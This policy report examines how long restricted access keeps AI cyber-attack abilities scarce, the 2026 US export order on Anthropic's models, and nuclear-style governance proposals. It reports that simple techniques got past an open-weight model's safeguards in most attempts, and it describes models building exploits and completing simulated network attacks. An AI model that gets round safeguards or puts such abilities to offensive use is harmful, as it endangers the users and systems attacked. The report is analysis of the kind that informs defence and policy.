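The rules at every level forbid extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage and interference in elections. Anthropic normally keeps records of what users do to look for misuse, and it keeps them for 30 days for Mythos models. This is awkward for security teams because their records may describe unfixed flaws. The company plans to let some customers store the records themselves while automated checks continue.

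An identity check cannot show what someone intends to do, and a two-day review leaves little time to find out. The easiest level of access to get therefore depends heavily on monitoring and on Anthropic's ability to close accounts.

Biologists and medical researchers can apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for access to abilities that Fable's safeguards restrict in fields such as protein design. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target. The case for giving these researchers early access differs from the case for security teams, because a biologist who learns how a pathogen could become more dangerous may still need years to develop a vaccine. A programmer who finds a flaw with the model can often use it to write the patch as well, which makes the approach unusually well suited to cybersecurity, according to Just Security.

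## How long restricted access keeps a capability scarce (2023–2026)

The value of giving defenders Claude Mythos Preview first depended on how soon other models gained its abilities and how much defenders could fix in the meantime.

### Why an ability spreads

The first developer to reach a capability usually pays the most for it. The cost then falls because newer chips do more work for the same money and researchers find methods that need less computing. Cottier estimates that the computing cost of matching GPT-3 fell by more than 85% in two years.

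In 2023, Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguished two effects of falling costs. More developers can reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer gets a better model for the same budget (the performance effect). The richest developers can therefore stay ahead even as the abilities they reached earlier become common.

Rivals also save work by using published results and distillation. But distillation requires access to the stronger model, so keeping Mythos Preview from the public may have slowed attempts to imitate it.

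### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, discussed how governments should respond to this spread in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She separated policies about the best model at any given time from policies about a fixed level of ability. Few organisations can train the best model because the cost keeps rising, but a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, gets cheaper every year. Toner wrote that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end laptop a couple of years later.

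She called the time before an ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do, possibly before any model can do it. Better forecasting therefore lengthens the buffer, as does delaying the release of open-weight models. Governments and companies could use that time to train the operators of power and water systems, build the best models into common security software, and plan how to recover from a major attack, though much of this work does not need AI.

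Toner supported short delays but opposed trying to indefinitely prevent dangerous abilities from spreading. She thought such a policy would fail and require increasingly intrusive controls. Some people had told her that the delay matters less than who has the best model, because defenders can use a newer model against attackers with an older one. She accepted that this could work in some cases, but saw it as one way to use the delay, not as a reason to restrict access indefinitely.

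She also admitted that a buffer might be too short for the work required. Someone might even find a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. There would then be no buffer, because nobody can recall those models.

### Measuring the lag

In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first estimate of the lag between closed and open-weight models in cyberattack skills. AISI tested two leading open-weight models, found earlier closed models with similar scores, and counted the months between the release dates.

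The first test used 70 short tasks, such as attacking a website or working out how a program operates without seeing its source code. The easiest suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest normally required an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

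AISI also ran the models on simulated networks, including the 32-step attack that Mythos Preview had completed in April. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considered this weaker evidence because it had only a few networks. It also could not tell whether a model had stopped because one step was too hard or because it could not keep a long plan going.

Together the two tests gave a lag of four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

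The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, so an attacker's costs could differ. But an attacker who waits a few months can get a similar ability for less money and afford more attempts.

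AISI warned that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The gains those two models made in April were among the largest AISI had seen, and the closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched all came before that jump.

Lyptus Research had reached a similar estimate in the spring by another method, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus measured tasks by how long they take human experts and found the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For the best closed models, this length was about three hours and had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models were also about 5.7 months behind, so they could handle tasks roughly half as long.

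Using more tokens can make up for some of that difference. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3-Codex use ten million tokens per task instead of two million, the length of the tasks it could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. If open-weight models benefit in the same way, an attacker could offset a lag of several months by running an older model for longer.

### Kimi K3

In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a new model from Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. They found it better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

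One test was ExploitBench, the set of 41 Chrome flaws on which Mythos Preview had excelled. It gives partial credit for progress towards a working exploit. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The American models reached that stage for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

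Kimi K3 did better on the 32-step network attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it six and seven times.

The lag therefore depends on what counts as catching up. Kimi K3's average was close to the 16 steps AISI recorded for Opus 4.6, a model about five months older. Its single complete attack came little more than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete one. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can try many times without being noticed. Kimi K3 had not caught up on full exploits.

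The scores also overstate the difference in what the public could do with each model. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The agencies could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

### Recognising a flaw and finding one

Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, argued in April that much of Mythos Preview's skill was already widely available. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he described testing small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, on the sections of code that contained flaws Anthropic had publicised. All eight models he tried found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

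The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. The larger version of gpt-oss produced an almost exact explanation of the flaw and a suitable repair, but Alibaba's Qwen3 32B classified the code as secure.

Fort's models had an easier task than Mythos Preview, because his team had already picked out the right section of code and sometimes hinted at what to check. Someone searching an operating system has to find that section among a huge number of harmless ones. Anthropic needed a thousand runs to find the OpenBSD flaw.

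False alarms also matter more in a full search. After Fort published his results, a reader said that one of the small models still flagged a flaw in FreeBSD's code after the repair. Fort then tested several models three times each on the repaired code. The larger gpt-oss was right every time, but three other models wrongly reported a flaw every time. A searcher cannot use a model to locate flaws if it gives the same answer for broken and repaired code.

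The small models were also less successful at planning an attack. Mythos Preview had split its FreeBSD exploit into 15 pieces because the flaw left too little room to send it all at once. None of the small models suggested this. Some suggested shorter attacks, which Fort did not test.

Fort replied that well-designed software can choose which code to examine and check the answers, so cheap models can do much of the remaining work. AISLE has a commercial interest in this argument, but its system had found more than 180 confirmed flaws since mid-2025 using models from several developers. This is good evidence of what specialists can do with ordinary models, but weaker evidence about novices.

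Mozilla got much better results searching Firefox with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6, which suggests that the model matters too, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. For skilled teams, the ability to find flaws was therefore probably less scarce than the ability to write exploits.

### GLM-5.3 and the autumn measurements

In August Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.3. In the Anthropic report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote on 29 September that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but CAISI had also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks.

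Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of cyber tests to place GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that was January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By this measure, GLM-5.3 was still weaker overall than Mythos Preview, even though it could do the kind of work that had led Anthropic to restrict that model.

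| Measurement | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Released January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Lyptus Research, spring 2026 | Open models in general | About 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026, short tasks | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4–5 months |
| AISI, July 2026, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry, autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

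The researchers used different tests, so the table does not show that the gap widened again in the autumn.

Closed models also kept improving. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a better-protected simulated network in every run they completed, though AISI had not planted a route for them to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a typical cost of $168 and a time of 15.4 hours for the newer model. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

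This result starts another adaptation buffer. If the lag remains four to seven months, an open-weight model could carry out the same attack between April and July 2027, or sooner if the lag is measured from the models' release. AISI's warning about sudden jumps applies to this projection too.

### Could defenders finish in six months?

If defenders have six months before an open-weight model catches up, the open-source part of Anthropic's programme gives a rough idea of how much they could repair in that time. By 2 November, just under seven months after the announcement, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 possible flaws, Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, and maintainers had patched 629. That averages about 930 reviews, 740 reports and 92 patches a month.

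Patching was by far the slowest step. At 92 flaws a month, maintainers would patch about 550 in six months and would need more than four and a half years to patch all 5,087.

This calculation assumes that every report needs a patch and that the dashboard counts every patch, but many reports turn out not to describe a security problem, and maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it. It also treats all flaws as equally urgent, although maintainers can repair the worst ones first.

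The remaining assumption is that maintainers keep working at the same speed. They patched roughly 100 flaws a month both before and after late August, even though reports more than doubled in the autumn. This suggests that the maintainers' time limited how many flaws were patched, but patches for the newest reports may still have been in progress.

| Scenario | Flaws to patch | Patches a month | Time needed |
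|---|---|---|---|
| Every report needs a patch | 5,087 | 92 | 55 months |
| A third of reports need a patch | 1,700 | 92 | 18 months |
| A third need a patch, and maintainers work three times as fast | 1,700 | 276 | 6 months |
| Every report needs a patch, and maintainers work nine times as fast | 5,087 | 828 | 6 months |

Restricting the model for a full year, with nothing else changed, would allow only about 550 more patches. More people to make repairs and better checks before reports go out would help much more. The actual window may have been shorter than six months, because GLM-5.3 came out in August. By the end of that month, maintainers had patched 421 flaws.

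Users remain at risk until a patch reaches them. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it delivers the updated browser, and anyone can study a fix to work out what was wrong. Ament, Edelman, Barry and colleagues at Epoch AI (2026) reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could do this without human help, and that it built attacks on six recent Firefox releases using about $1,000 of computing. A victim would only have to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords.

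For flaws like these, the important delay is between publishing a fix and getting it to users. Software developers can shorten that delay, but restricting a newer model does not stop attackers who already have GLM-5.3.

The Record reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovered old flaws. By December the NCSC wanted them to deal with flaws in internet-connected systems "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

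### The attacks of autumn 2026

The attacks the NCSC saw that autumn were much simpler than the ones in these tests. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had increased since September. Attackers were using software designed to test an organisation's defences, with cheap open models or closed models accessed through illegal resellers. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission.

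The attackers used old weaknesses. Their tools searched for internet-connected systems, tried lists of common passwords, and looked for unprotected interfaces between programs. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, they did not rely on known, unpatched flaws. AI made the work faster, cheaper and more thorough. The NCSC thought standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of this activity, and the tools were fairly easy to detect because they made so many attempts.

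EleutherAI argued in 2021 that withholding models was futile because the most dangerous actors could afford to build their own. In May 2025 the NCSC agreed that highly capable states could, but expected everyone else, including most attackers, to use existing models, as ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports. Even states sometimes chose the cheaper option of using existing models. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* describes Russian hackers adapting open models instead of developing their own. The FBI said both criminals and state-sponsored groups used Artex.

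Open models therefore helped attackers who could not have trained one, and saved work for some who perhaps could. This is evidence that well-funded actors are not the only ones who matter. The NCSC described a rise in incidents but did not compare the harm each group caused, so its account does not show which group did the most damage. The rise began the month after GLM-5.3 came out, but it cannot be attributed to that model because free attack tools such as Artex also appeared that year.

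The attacks are also weak evidence for restricting the most advanced models. Guessing a password does not require Mythos Preview, and repairing obscure flaws in operating systems would not have stopped these intrusions. Attackers can also get around a service's access rules through resellers.

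## Governments begin to decide who gets access (June–December 2026)

Until June 2026, AI companies had mostly decided for themselves who could use their strongest models. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw both models from all foreign users.

### The order of 12 June

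The Commerce Department's order covered foreigners living in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government worried that people could bypass Fable's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including American users, because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Checking the people who logged in would not have been enough, because many customers had built the models into their own software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a customer's foreign employees might be using a restricted model through an office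 tool that sent requests to it. The firm knew of no earlier case of the United States using export controls to restrict a particular frontier model.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of major American companies and government agencies. According to the letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), the permission also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Access now depended more on a person's employer than on their nationality. The list worked much like Project Glasswing's, except that the government had approved the organisations on it.

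The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the terms in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

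Mythos 5 took longer to return. In July only approved American institutions could use it, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, while Anthropic negotiated with the government over its other partners, including those abroad.

### A request to OpenAI

In June the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed and delayed the full public launch. It said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

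The government could also get this result without an export order. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework, under which developers could offer the government a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) questioned how voluntary this was. Anthropic had shown the government its model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks, but the government restricted it anyway. Any developer that received a request that month knew the government might restrict its model if it refused.

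The White House accord of 29 September added voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Both measures concern how a company checks its own work, and do not determine who may use a model or when the company may release it.

### What export law can reach

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain items abroad. Hoefer (2026) explains in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that these controls have long covered software, source code and technical data that is not public. A file of unpublished weights fits this system fairly well, but access to a service does not. Foreign users of Fable and Mythos received only the models' answers, while the weights stayed with Anthropic. Reddie found it debatable whether existing law lets the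 government treat such access as an export.

The order applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, under which giving controlled technology to a foreign national in America can count as an export. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had generally exempted its controls on emerging technology from this rule because it feared the effect on American business. Without such an exemption, a foreign doctoral student at an American university faces the same restrictions as one still in their home country.

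The Commerce Department gave the order in a private letter and never published it. It had used the same kind of letter in April 2025 to restrict Nvidia's sales of a chip to China, and the only public record of that letter was a filing by Nvidia, according to National Law Review.

Published information is largely outside the system. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. As *The Open Weight Paradox* points out, the rule did not cover models whose weights the developer had published. A developer could therefore need a licence to send its weights to one foreign laboratory, but not to post them on the internet. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025 but never removed it from the regulations.

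The exemption makes more sense than it first appears, because a licence requirement can do little after publication. A government enforces the requirement by telling an exporter not to send something, but anyone with a copy of a published model can send it on. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2 in mid-June, so foreign researchers who had just lost access to Fable could download a weaker model that no government could switch off.

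A developer that keeps the weights can withdraw a model, and its government can force it to. Shevlane had suggested that governments could set the rules for structured access. In June a government intervened, but it had no published rules to apply.

### Controls before publication

In a September article for Lawfare, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepted that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argued that export controls could still work, but "only at the right chokepoints", meaning the steps where a government can still block something that a developer or user needs.

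Most such steps come before release. Developers need large numbers of advanced chips for training, and on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using those chips remotely. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* describes official concern that Chinese companies were renting the chips through data centres in other countries. A company can also cut off rivals that are distilling its stronger model, though they can return under false names.

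These measures might delay the next open-weight model, but they don't affect the copies of GLM-5.3 already in circulation. Governments can still regulate companies that offer a published model as a service, and the Atlantic Council observes that most Western measures against Chinese models have taken this form. Such regulation doesn't reach anyone who runs the model on their own computers, as a careful attacker would.

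### Chinese models in American companies

By the autumn, American politicians were also worried about how many American companies relied on Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation. They had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, had built its own model on one of Moonshot's.

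The companies used Chinese models because they performed well, were cheaper, and could be adapted to the companies' own data. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). In August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60% of the tokens that American users requested through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. That figure excludes models that companies ran on their own machines.

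The chairs made 12 recommendations. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they wanted to ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on them. They also proposed a national programme to develop American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared testing facilities and "lawful access" to leading American models for training.

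Uren found the report vague about security. It warned that ordinary tests might miss hidden problems in Chinese models, but he thought this was probably true of any AI system. DoorDash already treated the Chinese models' outputs as untrusted. He considered dependence on cheap Chinese models the larger risk and welcomed the plan for an American alternative.

The proposed bans would protect some American organisations from a model that might be unreliable or hostile, but they would not keep it from anyone who wanted to misuse it. The American programme could even make dangerous abilities spread faster. The chairs objected to Chinese companies distilling American models without permission, but "lawful access" for training could let American open-weight developers do something similar with permission. If it worked, open-weight models would catch up with closed ones sooner, and defenders with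 early access to a closed model would have less time to make repairs.

The argument had started in the summer, when officials were considering wider restrictions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed Nvidia's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which opposed broad limits on open models. It stressed competition and customers' control over their own systems, but conceded that a developer cannot control weights after release. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* took a middle position, calling a ban a terrible idea but seeing no reason to exempt open models from requirements to reduce risk.

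### Countries that build on open weights

Other countries had more to lose if the supply of open-weight models stopped. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it came out in March, received money from a government programme and turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen. A few European projects used models from the French company Mistral instead. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counted six national projects based wholly or partly on Mistral's models, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones, but found none announced after February 2025.

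In October the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, asked what these countries would do if China stopped publishing its best models. The think tank's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by Vivek Chilukuri, responded to draft export controls that Beijing had announced that month and described them as a possible turn away from open weights. An earlier CNAS article, *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), had explained that President Xi Jinping wanted both to encourage open-source AI and to keep the technology secure, and that these aims conflict more as the models improve.

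China's draft rules would restrict exports of weights and source code for models above certain thresholds, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The thresholds include a size of at least two trillion parameters, which Kimi K3 meets, and a ranking among the world's ten best models. The draft would exempt open-source technology that is already public, and it promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, read the draft as a sign that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models, though it was not yet doing so.

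China's draft would restrict model weights, whereas the American order had cut off a service and left published weights alone. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the Chinese ministry said the restrictions would not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A laboratory in a third country could keep the Chinese weights it already had and repeat old experiments on them, but it might not get the next version. It could study the newest American models only for as long as Washington allowed.

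### Who should decide

One argument for letting companies decide who gets access is that they run the service. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the firms providing access are often best placed to deal with misuse. They also know their models better than most officials do. But Reddie points out that a company's commercial interests may differ from the public's, and that companies are having to judge users' intentions without clear rules. Company control can work quite well for researchers outside the United States. Anthropic's October programme, for instance, accepts applications from individuals. But rejected applicants and their governments have little recourse.

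The argument for letting national governments act quickly is that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. Hoefer thinks critics underestimate this point, since a government that waits for proof may act too late. He distinguishes two tests that officials could use. The first, which is the marginal-risk test under another name, restricts a model only if it lets an adversary do substantially more than existing tools do. The second restricts any model with a sensitive ability, even if existing tools already have it. The second test is easier to apply because officials need not keep track of every other model, but it could cover nearly every leading model. The June letter was private, so outsiders could not tell which test the government had used.

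Government control was worst for foreign researchers, because the June order excluded them by nationality, regardless of how careful their work or security was. Mint's *AI in the grip of state control?*, published in India, noted that the order excluded even foreign researchers at American laboratories, although American leadership in AI had depended partly on foreign talent. At the G7 summit, President Macron of France warned that an America able to "turn off the switch" overnight would harm its own AI companies and the economies relying on them. Saif Khan, a former US official, expected much of the world to shift somewhat towards Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). This would partly defeat the purpose of the order, because users would move from a service that checks for misuse to models that nobody monitors.

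Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law that was transparent, fair, based on technical facts, and applied equally to all leading developers. It had an interest in such a process because it had lost its two best models for nearly three weeks, and equal rules would also bind its competitors. Hoefer, who did not share that interest, reached a similar view. He wrote that the government already tests models before release through CAISI but has published no standard for which results lead to which restrictions.

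A law on publishing weights would also raise a free speech question. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thought it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but wanted any licensing system to include the protections that speech receives. The government had to persuade a judge before it could stop *The Progressive* from printing an article in 1979, but it used a letter to take Fable 5 away from users worldwide in 2026.

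With public rules, a researcher in Delhi or Warsaw would know before applying what evidence to provide. If the law required reasons, a rejected applicant would also learn why the application had failed. The rules would not guarantee access, because Congress could write a nationality test into the law, and foreign researchers have no vote on it.

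## The nuclear comparison applied to AI (2023–2026)

Several proposals for an international AI body copy the system of nuclear inspections. Such a body could keep a single government from deciding who gets access to a model. Other writers use the same history to argue that countries should guard chips and weights as they guard uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history. The heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman, have both pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*.

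### Proposals for an atomic agency for AI

In May 2023, Altman and two colleagues set out their version of the nuclear comparison in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which was about future systems far more capable than any that existed. Under their proposal, any project above a certain level of ability or computing power would answer to an international authority, which could inspect the system, require audits, test it against safety standards and limit how widely the developer deployed it. The authority could look for such projects by tracking computing power and electricity use. Companies could voluntarily adopt parts of the scheme at first, and individual countries could then put it into practice.

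Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit. OpenAI thought the models of 2023 carried risks similar to those of other internet technologies, so the plan would not have regulated a model like LLaMA. But OpenAI gave no figure for the threshold, so a developer cannot tell whether the authority would let it publish a stronger model's weights.

Three years later, no such agency existed. In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) complained that the United Nations had studied how countries use AI but had no technical staff who could examine the laboratories that make it. IAEA inspectors work inside nuclear plants, which gives countries without a nuclear programme an assurance they could not get for themselves. British and American institutes already test leading models before release, and Accascina asked why the other 191 countries should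 not have the same assurance.

On 21 September 2026 the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, called for an international institution that would set standards, help verify compliance and convene governments when AI reached certain levels of ability. Støre compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that 22 leaders endorsed the appeal, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France. The appeal is not binding and does not define the levels of ability. Without American and Chinese cooperation, inspectors could not enter most of the leading laboratories.

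Hatz's review suggests why that cooperation is hard to get. It covers a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. They argued that the later non-proliferation treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other, and that the United States and China do not yet share a comparable interest in restraint over AI.

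Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, also saw little hope of a binding treaty for now and proposed a standards body instead. His *Foreign Affairs* article of 3 December was translated into Greek as *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Trager, 2026). According to Actualno's Bulgarian summary, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, the body would check whether governments regulated their own developers properly, rather than send inspectors into companies. It would certify the governments that did, and encourage countries to trade AI technology only with certified partners.

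Trager's main precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries created in 1989 to fight money laundering. It publishes lists of countries with weak rules, and banks then avoid doing business there. About 200 jurisdictions now apply its standards. The threat of being listed works because a country cannot easily do without foreign banks. An AI version would put less pressure on a country that could manage with open-weight models, since anyone can download those without a trading partner's approval.

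### Deterrence, chips and weights in *Superintelligence Strategy*

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) borrows from both nuclear strategy and nuclear inspections. It proposes one policy for rival superpowers and another for terrorists and small hostile states. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

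The policy for superpowers is deterrence. If one country came close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, or that might escape its control, its rivals would have good reason to sabotage the project. They could start by spying on it and secretly corrupting its training, then launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power systems, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from racing ahead. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the situation, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend.

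Threats are less likely to restrain terrorists, so the strategy relies on non-proliferation to keep dangerous capabilities out of their hands. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". A seller would need a licence naming the chips and their buyer, and the buyer would have to report any resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to compare the chips with the records, and cameras that reveal tampering would watch the chips between visits. Officials would also confirm that old chips had been destroyed, so that nobody could secretly resell them.

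Unlike uranium, a chip can help enforce controls on its own use. It can estimate which country it is in by timing signals from several known places, and its built-in software could shut it down if someone moved it to a prohibited country. It could also stop working unless the supplier periodically renewed its permission. However, a chip's location does not show who is using it, so licences would have to cover rental customers as well as owners.

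Hendrycks and colleagues chose chips because they are physical objects made by very few companies, whereas data and methods are easy to copy. They also cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. This correlation supports limiting chips to hold back the strongest models, but it does not mean that a particular dangerous ability will always need the same amount of computing.

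Weights need a different kind of protection because they are information. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the abilities of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction "irreversibly proliferated" once a developer publishes it. They therefore want an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

They do not expect companies to protect weights from a superpower's best spies. Security that tight could take years to build and would drive away foreign researchers. Chinese nationals, they write, make up at least a tenth of the researchers in most American AI companies. They would settle for security that stops well-funded terrorists and employees who leak a model on principle. The strategy thus accepts that China may learn American methods, though it lists research ideas alongside weights as secrets worth protecting.

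The strategy recommends checking the identity and purpose of outside researchers. A virologist who studies dangerous pathogens could then use model abilities that the developer blocks for anonymous customers, but would lose access after attempting to misuse them. Anthropic and OpenAI set up programmes of this kind in 2026. Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind has proposed a stricter rule for hardware, under which only countries with good enough domestic regulation could have powerful chips. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* describes Belfield's proposal as a non-proliferation regime for AI.

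### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, oppose building AI policy around non-proliferation. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) proposes resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, as the main answer to catastrophic risks. They consider non-proliferation infeasible and probably counterproductive, according to the Austin ML Journal Club's summary of the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

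Kapoor and Narayanan gave their reasons more fully in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Nuclear controls were very costly but partly enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no equivalent for AI, since the main techniques are public and rivals can match the best models within months. To keep a dangerous ability scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, and then perhaps services too. They expect each failure to bring demands for stricter rules, and ask supporters of non-proliferation to say in advance how strict they would let the rules become.

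They also call non-proliferation brittle because it depends on a single point of control. If someone discovers a much cheaper way to train models, that control fails everywhere at once. A country that relied on it and neglected other defences would then suffer more than one that had expected the ability to spread.

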